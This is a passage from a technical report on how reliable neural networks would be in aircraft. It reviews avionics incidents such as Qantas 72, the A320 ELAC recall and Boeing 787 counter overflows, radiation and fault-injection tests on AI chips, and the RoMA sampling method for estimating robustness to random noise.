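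**Ageing and contamination** build up over years. The FAA (2025) ordered airlines to replace certain flight-control modules on the Airbus A350 after hydraulic fluid reached an electronic card and the aircraft lost control of an outboard aileron. The FAA (2025) also proposed a life limit on A350 modules because their solder joints were wearing out. Scratches and dirt on a camera lens accumulate in a similar way. A rate of such problems measured on new aircraft would be too low for old ones, and a scratched lens affects every flight until somebody replaces it.

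**False data and communication faults** are more varied. A link can lose a message, delay it or deliver it with flipped bits. Checks attached to the message catch most flipped bits, but not a value that was already wrong when the sending computer put it in the message. The Qantas accident described below began with false values of this kind, and the investigators found only three cases of the fault in 128 million hours of operation.

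**Weather and light** differ from the other types of disturbance because low sun, haze and wet runways are ordinary conditions, not faults. Most of them don't affect a conventional altimeter, so accident investigators have little reason to count them. Weather archives can show how often an airport has fog, but not how often the sun shines directly into a camera on final approach. A developer would have to collect that data with the camera itself.

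**Software state** can also change during long operation. A frozen network that processes one image at a time keeps nothing from the previous image, but the conventional software around it may run for weeks without resetting its clocks, counters and buffers. The Boeing 787 had two faults of this kind.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending intermittent false values. These units supply measurements such as airspeed, altitude and attitude to the rest of the aircraft. Two minutes later, the flight control computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

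*In-flight upset* (2011), by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traced the accident to two faults that had to coincide. The first was in the reference unit, whose processor probably combined the value of one measurement with the label of another. An altitude, for example, could be sent out labelled as an angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The unit's built-in tests did not check for this, and the unit marked the false air data as valid and kept producing spikes until someone switched it off.

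The second fault was in the software of the flight control computers, which compared the angle of attack from all three units. If the first or second value deviated from the other two, the computers held an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This stopped nearly every spike, but it failed if another spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, as happened on this flight. The other two units worked normally throughout, so the aircraft had enough correct data to ignore the false values.

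Airbus had put the design through peer review, a system safety assessment, simulation and testing in 1991 and 1992, but none of these exposed the weakness. The ATSB concluded that, in this process, Airbus had not fully considered frequent spikes from a single unit.

Nobody knows what made the processor start mislabelling data. The investigators judged that a software bug, a hardware fault, vibration, temperature and electromagnetic interference were each unlikely causes. They did not have enough evidence to decide whether a particle had struck a chip. Dyer and colleagues call radiation "probably implicated", which is a stronger claim than the official finding supports.

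Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with the fault, then redesigned the algorithm. At Airbus's request, the maker of the reference unit improved the built-in tests, but it could do little to prevent the fault itself without knowing its cause.

The ATSB also classed the software flaw's effect as hazardous and compared its rate with the certification limit for that class, which is on the order of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. A330s and the closely related A340s had flown more than 28 million hours with only one such upset, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the flaw was within the limit. The software standards don't assign probabilities to design errors. Investigators could judge this one by its observed rate only because the aircraft had flown for years with the flaw in place.

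Three cases of spikes in 128 million unit hours would mean about one a year in the example fleet, if each aircraft carried three units. This average overstates the risk for most aircraft and greatly understates it for a few, because two of the three cases involved the same unit and the ATSB thought it likely that only a small number of units were susceptible.

### JetBlue Flight 1230 and the A320 recall

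On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. According to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, from France's accident investigation bureau (BEA), the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds. The autopilot then corrected it.

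Suspicion fell on the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which move control surfaces on the tail and wings. According to the BEA notice, the event likely happened while control was switching from one ELAC to another. JetBlue's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, lists the second ELAC as the cause. Mechanics replaced it, and the system then passed its test.

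Four weeks after the flight, Airbus told operators that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure (Airbus' *ATA 27*, 2025). Earlier versions were not affected. L104 was a safety improvement meant to protect against loss of control in flight, according to FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*.

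EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to remove the L104 software from affected aircraft before their next flight. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes* (2025), the order covered some 6,000 aircraft, about 60% of the A320 family then in service. Most only had to go back to the previous version, L103+, but about 1,000 older aircraft needed different hardware. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated three hours of labour per US aircraft.

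There is less public evidence for a particle strike than the scale of the recall might suggest. Airbus (2025) stated that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), Ryden and Dyer found this puzzling, because radiation that day was normal for the altitude and the big storm came almost two weeks later. Their objection was to the word "intense", since an ordinary cosmic ray can also flip a bit. Dyer and colleagues later said that one probably caused the event.

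The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not determined the cause. Its preliminary account, available through the independent database NTSB Reports (2025), does not mention radiation and lists ELAC software design only as "a possible contributing factor". The EASA *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order on 8 July 2026, still uses similar wording for an ELAC malfunction. EASA's website says more definitely that a software update introduced the susceptibility.

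Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains why software can make a computer more vulnerable to radiation. Airliners rarely use radiation-hardened chips, because these are bigger, heavier and slower, so designers assume that some bits will flip and include ways to cope with this. The main defence is redundancy, in which several channels do the same calculation and the others outvote a channel that an upset has corrupted. Error-correcting memory repairs many flipped bits but does not protect the processor's registers and cache.

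Software can add another layer of protection. Daniels worked on landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit inverted. If an upset changed one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from another. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that it lacked enough protection of this kind. Daniels makes clear that this is informed guesswork, because Airbus has not published the details.

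Airlines removed the suspected weakness, without knowing exactly how it worked, by going back to an earlier version with a good service record. The July 2026 directive also allows later ELACs that Airbus has approved for installation. An airline that found a problem in a retrained network could likewise go back to the previous one, as long as the aircraft's other systems still worked with it.

### The Boeing 787 power counter

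Boeing found the third fault in laboratory tests, before it had harmed anyone. Each of the 787's main generators has a control unit, and each unit's software contained a counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power. The unit then went into a failsafe mode. The FAA did not give the size of the counter, but the period suggests a familiar mistake. A signed 32-bit counter that goes up a hundred times a second runs out after

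2³¹ ÷ 100 = 21,474,836 seconds, or about 248.6 days.

A 787 has four main generators, so it can tolerate the loss of one. But if maintenance staff had switched on all four control units at the same time, all four would shut down together on day 248, whatever the phase of flight. The aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, which could lead to loss of control. Redundancy gave no protection because the units shared both their software and their starting time. A fault tree that multiplied four small failure rates would have given a negligible probability for this shutdown, which was certain to happen.

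In a directive published in the Federal Register (2015), the FAA required airlines to switch the power off at least every 120 days. Each shutdown took about an hour of work and cost $85. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required a permanent repair, giving operators 12 months to install new software in all six generator control units, including the two that do not serve the main generators. Once an aircraft had the new software, it no longer needed the shutdowns.

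The 787's flight controls had a similar problem. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016), all three flight control modules might reset together after 22 days of continuous power. The FAA again ordered regular power cycling.

These faults depend on the hours since the last restart, so a rate per flight hour would be misleading. The risk is zero for months and then jumps to certainty. Testers who started from a freshly booted computer would miss any such fault in the software that feeds the network, however many images they used.

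### Why incident records cannot supply a network's error rate

Suppose engineers want the error rate of a new camera network that estimates height. They could list the disturbances it will meet and add up their contributions:

wrong answers per flight hour = sum over all disturbances of (rate of the disturbance × probability of a wrong answer when it occurs)

Service records help with the first factor, but the second depends on the network, and a network that has not flown has no service record. In the example fleet, a disturbance that occurs once in 100,000 hours would produce 135 wrong heights a year if the network got nine in ten disturbed images wrong. If it got only one in a million wrong, the fleet would have fewer than one wrong height every 6,000 years on average.

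Records from conventional systems show how wide the gap between disturbance and consequence can be:

| Event | Observed frequency | Events a year in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Upset in four megabits of memory | 1 per 200 flight hours | 75,000 |
| Upset that changes more than one bit in that memory | 1 per 10,000 flight hours | 1,500 |
| Data spikes from a reference unit (three per aircraft) | 3 in 128 million unit hours | About 1 |
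| Pitch-down caused by such spikes | 1 in 28 million flight hours | About 0.5 |

The upsets and the spikes may be unrelated, so the rows are not stages of one process. Still, voting, filtering and error correction evidently let an aircraft absorb a great many flipped bits before anyone on board notices. Engineers designed these protections around conventional software. If a network replaced the A330's angle-of-attack algorithm, it might ignore spikes 1.2 seconds apart and respond badly to a single one, and the 28 million hours would not help predict which spike patterns would cause trouble.

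Even the first factor is hard to extract from incident reports. Investigators open a case when a disturbance has got past the defences and someone has noticed. Dyer and colleagues found perhaps three other cases like JetBlue's since 2004 in NASA's voluntary reporting system, and wonder whether there are many more. The A380 landing-gear software counted how often it found corrupted data, but Daniels still says it would be interesting to know how often upsets occur in practice. The difficulty is greater for a new kind of sensor. A scratched camera lens has no effect on an aircraft that does not navigate by camera, so operators of existing fleets have had no reason to report how often lenses get scratched or how badly.

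A service record also applies to only one version of a system. L103+ had flown without known trouble of this kind, but its record was no guide to how L104 would perform. Retraining a network can change every weight in it, so an operator would have less reason to rely on the old record after retraining than after a modest software update.

Incident records are more useful for choosing what to test. Engineers can replay the Qantas spikes through a candidate network, give it mislabelled values, or run its computer for months without a restart. Such tests would cover the failures investigators have already explained. But before October 2008, no engineer working from a list of past accidents would have thought to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

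## Irradiation and fault-injection experiments on neural networks

Engineers can repeatedly reproduce a flipped bit, the suspected cause of the fault in the JetBlue A320's flight-control computer. They can put a chip in a beam of neutrons or protons while it runs a network, or use software to flip bits of their choice. Both methods help estimate the probability that the network gives a wrong answer once a disturbance has occurred, which service records can't supply for a new network.

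### From particle strike to wrong answer

A neutron carries no electric charge and usually passes through a chip without effect. Occasionally one hits an atomic nucleus and knocks out charged fragments, which leave a trail of charge. A memory cell flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0 if it collects more than its critical charge, which IEC's *Process management for avionics* (2012) defines as the smallest charge that causes such an effect. The cell will still store the next value correctly.

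The effect on a network depends heavily on which bit flips. Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for a fraction:

weight = ± 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

A weight of 0.5 has an exponent of 126 (01111110 in binary) and a fraction of zero. If a particle flips the first bit of the exponent, the exponent becomes 254 (11111110) and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If it flips the last bit of the fraction instead, the weight becomes 0.50000006, which makes no practical difference.

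Networks on small computers often use 8-bit integers. In the usual format, the first bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a weight of 3 is 00000011. Flipping the first bit gives 10000011, which is −128 + 3 = −125. This changes the weight by 128 steps, the most a single flip can change an 8-bit weight.

The network then multiplies the weight by an activation, a number passed on from the previous layer, and adds the product to many others. If the activation is zero for this image, the product is zero and the corrupted weight has no effect. If the activation is 1, the sum comes to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, because the corrupted term is far larger than the others. Later steps can still remove the error. Two common ones are ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. Large negative errors therefore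 tend to disappear, while large positive ones tend to reach the last layer, where they can give the wrong label the highest score.

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, sort the outcomes of faults into three kinds: masked faults, which have no effect on the output; crashes, which stop the program or the whole computer; and silent errors, which change the output without warning. They call a silent error critical if it changes the classification or the detected objects, and tolerable if it only shifts the scores. A timer can detect a crash, because the outputs stop arriving, but it can't detect a critical error.

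### Upsets per flight hour

Engineers estimate how often bits flip in a memory with a simple product:

upsets per hour = particle flux × sensitivity per bit × number of bits

The *Single Event Effects Mitigation Techniques Report* (Mutuel, 2016), written for the FAA, uses a flux of 6,000 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. This is a deliberately high figure for 40,000 feet and 45° latitude, about twice what a research aircraft measured in 1997.

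In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) estimate a sensitivity of 20.49 FIT per megabit at ground level, where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours. With the conversion factor in Mutuel's report, this corresponds to a cross-section of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ cm² per bit. The cross-section is the number of upsets divided by the number of particles per square centimetre.

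A network with 100 megabytes of weights has 8 × 10⁸ bits, so the estimate is

6,000 × 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 8 × 10⁸ ≈ 0.007 upsets per flight hour,

or one about every 140 hours. The example fleet would have about 105,000 a year. Saab's 1996 measurement implied roughly one an hour for the same network, so memory of the kind Li and colleagues assumed is over a hundred times less sensitive per bit. They extrapolated their figure from an older generation of chips, and it applies to memory on the processor chip itself. Large networks usually keep their weights in separate memory chips with a different sensitivity, so the estimate is only a rough guide.

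Most upsets have no visible effect. Mutuel gives an average of 10 to 100 upsets per functional failure for electronics in general and recommends assuming 10 when no better data are available. On that assumption, upsets in the network's memory would cause 7 × 10⁻⁴ failures per flight hour, which is 70 times the limit for a major failure condition.

### Which flips change the answer

Li and colleagues were among the first to measure how hardware faults affect modern networks. They ran four image classifiers on simulated accelerators, which are chips that speed up a network's arithmetic. In each run they flipped one random bit and compared the top label with that of a fault-free run. They repeated this 3,000 times for every latch, a small circuit that holds one bit during a calculation.

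When AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, used 32-bit floating-point numbers, 0.38% of the injected faults changed its top label. In the version examined most closely, ReLU and pooling masked 84% of faults before the last layer. Only bit flips in the high-order bits of the exponent mattered. Flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0, because correct values cluster around zero and a 0-to-1 flip moves them far from it.

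How often a fault changed AlexNet's answer depended heavily on the number format. With a 32-bit format that could represent values up to about two million, 7.19% of faults changed the answer. With another 32-bit format that could only represent values up to 32, the share was about 240 times smaller. When a format has more range than the network needs, a flipped bit can cause a larger error.

Deeper networks also tolerated faults better. Li and colleagues injected another 3,000 faults into each type of buffer, the small memories where an accelerator keeps weights and image data for reuse. About 3% to 4% of faults in the weight buffer changed the top label in the three deeper networks, compared with 66% in ConvNet, which has only five layers. Mutuel's range of 10 to 100 upsets per failure therefore fits the deeper networks but is far too high for ConvNet.

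At 0.007 upsets per flight hour, with 3% to 4% of them causing a wrong answer, unprotected weights would produce 2 to 3 × 10⁻⁴ wrong answers per hour. This estimate may be too low, because a flipped weight stays in memory and can cause wrong answers on later images too.

Li and colleagues judged their results against a limit for cars of 10 FIT per chip, or 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. At ground level, where cars drive, the flux is about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour. A chip that just met the car limit would fail about 460 times as often at cruise altitude, or 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour. That rate is acceptable for a major failure condition but about 46 times too high for a hazardous one.

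### Neutron beams and graphics processors

The simulated accelerator left out the control logic that schedules the work, the main processor and the main memory, whereas a particle beam hits whatever is in its path. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues put two Nvidia graphics processors, the K40 and the V100, in neutron beams while they ran networks that classify images or locate objects in them. Each network ran for at least 24 hours of beam time. In all, the chips received as many neutrons as they would in 380,000 years at ground level. At cruise altitude, that would take about 7 million hours, or half a year of flying for the example fleet.

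Crashes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. The table shows what share of silent errors were critical in the networks that locate objects. The tests compared chips with and without error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra check bits so the hardware can repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two.

| Network | Chip | Critical share, ECC off | Critical share, ECC on |
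|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | K40 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | K40 | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3, 16-bit | V100 | Not tested | 21% |
| YOLOv3, 32-bit | V100 | Not tested | 27% |

Some of the rise with ECC on is expected, because ECC removes mostly harmless errors and leaves the worse ones. But ECC reduced silent errors overall by only 14% to 22%. Together, these figures imply that ECC made critical errors four to six times as frequent, which is hard to explain. The researchers conclude only that ECC failed to reduce critical errors. They published relative rates to protect commercially sensitive information, so a safety engineer could not get a failure rate per hour from the study.

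The errors that ECC does not correct come largely from the way a graphics processor runs calculations in groups of 32, called warps. If a single particle upsets the circuit that schedules the warps, all 32 results in a warp can be wrong at once, which corrupts a rectangular block of the layer's output.

To test whether software could reproduce this, the same researchers injected 2,000 faults of each type into YOLOv3. A mixture of fault types, including some that corrupted a whole warp, produced a share of critical errors close to that in the beam. Single-bit flips, which such studies usually use, gave a share 3.5 times lower than the mixture's with 16-bit numbers and 8.7 times lower with 32-bit numbers. The agreement with the beam is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers injected faults only on images that had already produced critical errors in the beam, and such images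 may be unusually prone to them.

Later work supports the main point, though. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes a gate-level simulation of a commercial-class graphics processor that took more than three million simulator hours. Single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors, and the errors formed regular patterns aligned with the warps.

Silent errors may do less harm on smaller chips. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) tested a low-power processor on several programs, including one that recognises handwritten digits, and judged 96% of the silent errors tolerable.

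### AI chips tested for space

Plans to run AI in orbit have led to tests that do give absolute rates. Google put its Trillium data-centre accelerator in a proton beam while the chip ran several workloads, including a transformer, the type of network behind language models (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025).

Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+*, tested a chip closer to what a small aircraft computer might use. It combined ordinary processors with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a block of circuitry that engineers configure after manufacture. The chip ran ResNet-20, a small image classifier, under Linux without special protection.

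Mutuel accepts either protons or neutrons for testing aircraft equipment. If the protons are a fair substitute for neutrons, multiplying each cross-section by 6,000 gives a rough rate at cruise altitude. The last column assumes one such chip on each aircraft in the example fleet.

| Event | Cross-section, cm² | Per flight hour | Events a year in the example fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillium: silent error | 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.6 to 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 540 to 810 |
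| Trillium: memory error that ECC could not repair | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 270 |
| Trillium: system crash | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| FPGA board: interruption | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 15 |
| FPGA board: wrong labels | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 |

Trillium had two to three times as many silent errors as crashes and unrepairable memory errors combined, the reverse of the pattern on the graphics processors. But Google counted corrupted data whether or not it would have changed the final answer. If a quarter of the silent errors were critical, roughly the share found with YOLOv3, the chip would give wrong answers at about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which is the limit for a major failure condition. Most of the silent errors came from the logic circuits and the memory on the processor chip. Google Research's *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* names the separate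 high-bandwidth memory as the most sensitive part, but that refers to damage from accumulated radiation, which matters more for chips that spend years in orbit.

The FPGA figures are based on seven interruptions and two episodes of wrong labels, so the true rates could be several times higher or lower. The board also classified images for only about 2.3 seconds in every 40, so a network that ran continuously might produce wrong labels much more often.

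One of those two episodes is especially relevant to aircraft. The network classified 61 images correctly, then labelled the next 39 "bird", although none of the test images showed a bird. The outputs arrived at the normal pace, and the system log, a memory test and the power readings all looked normal. Memon and colleagues reloaded the chip after every 100 images, so they don't know how long the fault would have lasted.

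A rule that accepts an answer when three successive images produce the same one, as in the earlier example based on EASA's nine steps, would have missed this fault. A check for answers that stay the same while the images change might have caught it, although successive images from an aircraft's camera normally show much the same scene.

All nine events occurred under a wide beam that also covered the board's separate memory chip, which had no ECC, and none under a narrow beam aimed mainly at the processor. Memon and colleagues don't attribute the events to the memory, even though this pattern points to it, because the wide-beam runs came later, when the board had already absorbed more radiation.

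Most recent work on transformers injects faults through software. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) introduces LLMFI, a tool that injects several fault patterns into language models at different stages of producing an answer. A language model feeds each word it generates back into itself, so an early error can alter everything that follows. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) studies soft errors at the level of single processor instructions.

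*ReaLM* (2025) injected random bit flips only into the calculations, assuming that ECC can handle memory faults. Google's test supports the emphasis on calculations, but it also recorded 203 memory errors that ECC detected but could not repair. The graphics-processor results suggest that independent flips understate the severity of real faults, although ReaLM partly offsets this by concentrating the flips in the more significant bits.

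### What beams and simulations each miss

Beam tests reveal failures that a simulation's designers did not think to include. Li and colleagues injected no faults into control logic or the main processor, though such faults can crash a whole program. A simulation that restores the network after each fault would also miss 39 wrong answers in a row.

*Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026) describes neutron-beam tests of a spiking network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. The network ran on an FPGA and recognised handwritten digits. Its accuracy stayed near 82% in runs of about 20 minutes, but suddenly collapsed in two of six runs of about four hours. The researchers' simulations had covered only upsets in the memory that holds the connection weights, and they suspect that other faults were involved. The network was also still learning during the long runs, so the result may not apply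 to a network with fixed weights.

A beam test can't easily show where a fault began. Memon and colleagues saw nine events and could not trace any to a component, whereas Li and colleagues, using simulation, could identify which bit of which number format mattered. Engineers can also run a simulation before the chip exists. Better-protected equipment produces fewer events in a beam, so testing it takes longer exposures. In a simulation, engineers inject the faults themselves, so they can learn what share of faults do harm but not how often faults occur.

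The most accurate simulations are very slow. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate that evaluating a single configuration of matrix multiplication at the level of circuit design would take 480,000 hours, or 55 years on one machine.

A safety assessment needs both kinds of evidence, but the rules have been slow to require either. According to *Incorporation of Atmospheric Neutron Single Event Effects Analysis* (2011), upsets can cause several orders of magnitude more faults than permanent breakdowns do, but safety assessments at that time did not have to count them. SAE International's *Development of Atmospheric Neutron Single Event Effects Analysis* (2018) now gives engineers an example procedure, and according to the IEC standard, they can include upset rates in the existing assessment like any other fault rate.

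Mutuel recommends testing both the components and the complete unit at level A, and using test data on similar parts at level B. At level C, Mutuel considers a fault model sufficient. EASA's Issue 02 limits networks to level C, so an applicant who followed this advice could rely on simulation alone. A simulation that used only single-bit flips might understate critical errors severalfold.

### Defences and what they cost

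ECC works best on stored weights. Mutuel reports that ECC protected main memory well on the C-17, a military transport aircraft. Fast memory that could detect a flipped bit but not repair it needed attention every two or three hours, and unprotected chips might need a reboot every 200 to 300 hours. The disappointing results on graphics processors come from tests of faults in the processor, not in its main memory.

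A common form of ECC adds eight check bits to every 64 data bits, which takes an eighth more memory. ECC also made crashes up to 30% more frequent on the K40, because it halts the program when it finds two flipped bits in a word. If 2% of upsets change more than one bit, as in Saab's test, ECC would leave about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ multi-bit upsets per flight hour in the 100-megabyte network and turn many of them into crashes.

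Duplicated computation catches arithmetic errors. The computer runs the network twice on each image and compares the results, which roughly doubles the work. With a third run, it can use the result that two runs agree on. Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, consider duplication too expensive for products such as cars, but aircraft makers already require redundant hardware for safety-critical systems. Comparing every intermediate value would raise many needless alarms, because most errors disappear before the last layer. And if both runs read the same corrupted weight, they give the same wrong answer. Separate computers avoid that problem, although redundant networks can share other weaknesses.

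Checking the arithmetic with sums takes less computation. Most of a network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. If A × B = C, adding the rows of A together and multiplying the result by B must give the column totals of C. A mismatch larger than normal rounding reveals an error, and the check takes a small fraction of the computation needed to repeat the multiplication. ReaLM adapts this idea to language models by considering which errors are likely to matter.

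**Limits on activation values** can detect dangerous errors because these errors are usually very large. Li and colleagues recorded the range of values in each layer during normal operation, added a 10% margin and treated anything outside it as an error. In AlexNet's first layer, normal values ran from about −692 to 663, so a value of 10³⁸ is easy to detect. Across 180,000 injected faults, the check caught 92.5% of those that changed the answer. It cut the accelerator's estimated rate of wrong answers by 96% with 32-bit floating-point numbers and by 70% with 16-bit ones.

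The check also raised needless alarms for about 10% of all injected faults, which were harmless. If 10 faults in 1,000 would change the answer, it would catch about nine of them and raise 98 needless alarms. These do little harm if the computer can reload the weights and process the image again. A greater weakness is that the check suits only number formats whose range is much wider than the network's normal values. Li and colleagues left out the narrower formats and ConvNet, where corrupted values look normal. An 8-bit weight that changes from 3 to −125 could escape detection for the same reason.

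**Selective hardening** protects only the sensitive bits. Triplicating a latch makes it 3.5 times as large and cuts its error rate by a factor of a million. Li and colleagues estimated that using triplication only for the most sensitive bits, and two weaker designs for others, would cut latch errors a hundredfold for 20% to 25% more latch area. An avionics company that buys finished chips can't harden their latches, but it can choose a suitable number format. Changing from the 32-bit format with a maximum of about two million to the one with a maximum of 32 reduced AlexNet's estimated rate of wrong answers from faults in the arithmetic circuits from 0.42 to 0.002 FIT.

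**Periodic reloading** replaces the weights in use with a clean copy from protected storage. This limits how long upsets last but doesn't prevent them. At 0.007 upsets per flight hour, an unprotected 100-megabyte network has about a 7% chance of at least one flipped weight after ten hours. If the computer reloads the weights just before a five-minute approach, the chance of a flip by touchdown is about 0.06% at the same rate, and the actual chance is lower because there are fewer neutrons near the ground.

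Memon and colleagues reloaded the system as part of their test procedure but did not measure the benefit of doing so. The reload rewrote the weights and the FPGA's configuration but left the operating system and the main processor unchanged. It would not have resolved the seven interruptions, of which two needed a program restart, four needed a reboot or reset, and one needed a full power cycle.

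## Sampling methods that estimate errors under random input noise

Beam tests and fault injection show how a network behaves when its computer malfunctions. A computer that is working correctly can still receive a noisy image, so a safety assessment also needs the probability that noise will make the network give a wrong answer. The simplest way to estimate this probability is to add random noise to an image many times and count the errors. But if the network errs on one noisy copy in ten million, an engineer who tries a million will probably see no errors. Levy and Katz fit a curve to the network's scores and use it to calculate the probability. Other researchers avoid assuming a particular curve, and either compute only an upper bound or direct their sampling towards inputs that cause errors.

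### Worst-case and probabilistic robustness

Take an image x₀ that the network N labels correctly. N has worst-case local robustness at x₀ if no perturbation of size ε or less changes the label:

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε: argmax N(x) = argmax N(x₀)

Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.04 lets every pixel become up to 0.04 brighter or darker, about 10 steps on the usual 0–255 scale.

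Formal verification checks whether any input in a given set causes an error, so a network fails if it gets one image wrong among trillions. That suits settings where an attacker may search for that image. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argue that most applications can accept some risk, and that a manufacturer cannot learn from a failed check how fragile the network is. They propose measuring the probability of an error instead.

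Levy and Katz use a version that counts only confident errors. Their probabilistic local robustness, or plr, is

plr(x₀) = P( x gets the same label as x₀, or its wrong label scores below δ )

where x is a random input within ε of x₀. The probability of a confident error is 1 − plr. They leave out hesitant errors, since these can trigger a warning to the crew.

A network that is vulnerable to small crafted perturbations can still be robust to random noise of the same strength. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, cite evidence that random noise must typically be about √d times as strong as a crafted perturbation to cause a misclassification, where d is the number of input values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the factor is about 55.

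### How RoMA works

RoMA, the sampling method that Levy and Katz devised, has six steps:

1. Make n noisy copies of x₀, each within ε of it.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest score it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), using the Anderson–Darling test, which pays particular attention to the tails.
4. If they do not, apply the Box–Cox transformation described below and test again. If the scores still fail, stop without an answer.
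5. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores, and from these the z-score, z = (δ − μ)/σ. This is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the confidence threshold.
6. Look up how much of a normal distribution lies beyond z. That share is the estimated probability of a confident error.

RoMA needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so an engineer could use it on a network whose supplier keeps the weights secret.

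In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 noisy copies of an image with ε = 0.04. The highest wrong scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. With a threshold of 0.6,

z = (0.6 − 0.499) / 0.059 = 1.712,

so about 4.3% of noisy copies should produce a confident error, and plr is about 95.7%. The published example gives a z-score of 1.741 and a plr of 95.91%. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because the largest z-score compatible with the rounded inputs is 1.735. A standard deviation of 0.058 would give exactly 1.741, so a misprint seems likely. It hardly matters here, but it would matter near aviation's strictest target. At z = 6, where the probability is about 10⁻⁹, the same small change in the standard deviation nearly doubles the probability.

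The example also shows that an image can get a high plr even if the network mislabels it about half the time. The scores add up to 1, so a wrong label that scores above 0.5 is always the network's answer. With a mean score of 0.499, that happens on about 49% of the noisy copies. Most of these errors score below 0.6 and count towards robustness, so the plr is nearly 96%. In an aircraft, the crew would receive many warnings.

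### Fitting a curve to the tail

Only 1,282 of the 10,000 images that Levy and Katz tested, fewer than 13%, produced normally distributed scores at first. The others needed the Box–Cox transformation, which stretches or squeezes the scale on which the scores lie:

y = (x^λ − 1)/λ, or y = ln x if λ = 0

Standard software finds the λ that brings the data closest to a normal distribution. For one image, λ was 0.534, and the transformed scores had a mean of −0.79 and a standard deviation of 0.092. The threshold has to go through the same formula, which turns 0.6 into about −0.45. The z-score was 3.71, which corresponds to roughly one confident error in 10,000 noisy copies.

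The Anderson–Darling test does not guarantee that the result is sound, although Levy and Katz write that it does. If 1,000 scores pass the test, they do not visibly depart from a bell curve, but they contain almost no information about events much rarer than one in 1,000.

Civil engineers have the same problem estimating the probability of rare collapses. In *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026), one of 1,000 simulated earth slopes failed. A lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) fitted to all 1,000 results gave a failure probability of 2.4 × 10⁻³. Importance sampling, which draws extra samples from the region where failures occur and corrects for doing so, gave 9.1 × 10⁻⁴. The fitted curve was already too high by a factor of 2.7 at a probability of about one in 1,000. This error was on the safe side, but if the true tail is thicker than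 the fitted one, the estimate is too low, and the error can grow quickly at lower probabilities.

### Differences between categories

Levy and Katz ran RoMA on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. The network was VGG16, a widely used image classifier, with ε = 0.04, a threshold of 0.6 and 1,000 noisy copies of each image. The whole run took 37 minutes. These are some of the results:

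| Category | Average probability of a confident error | Standard deviation between images |
|---|---|---|
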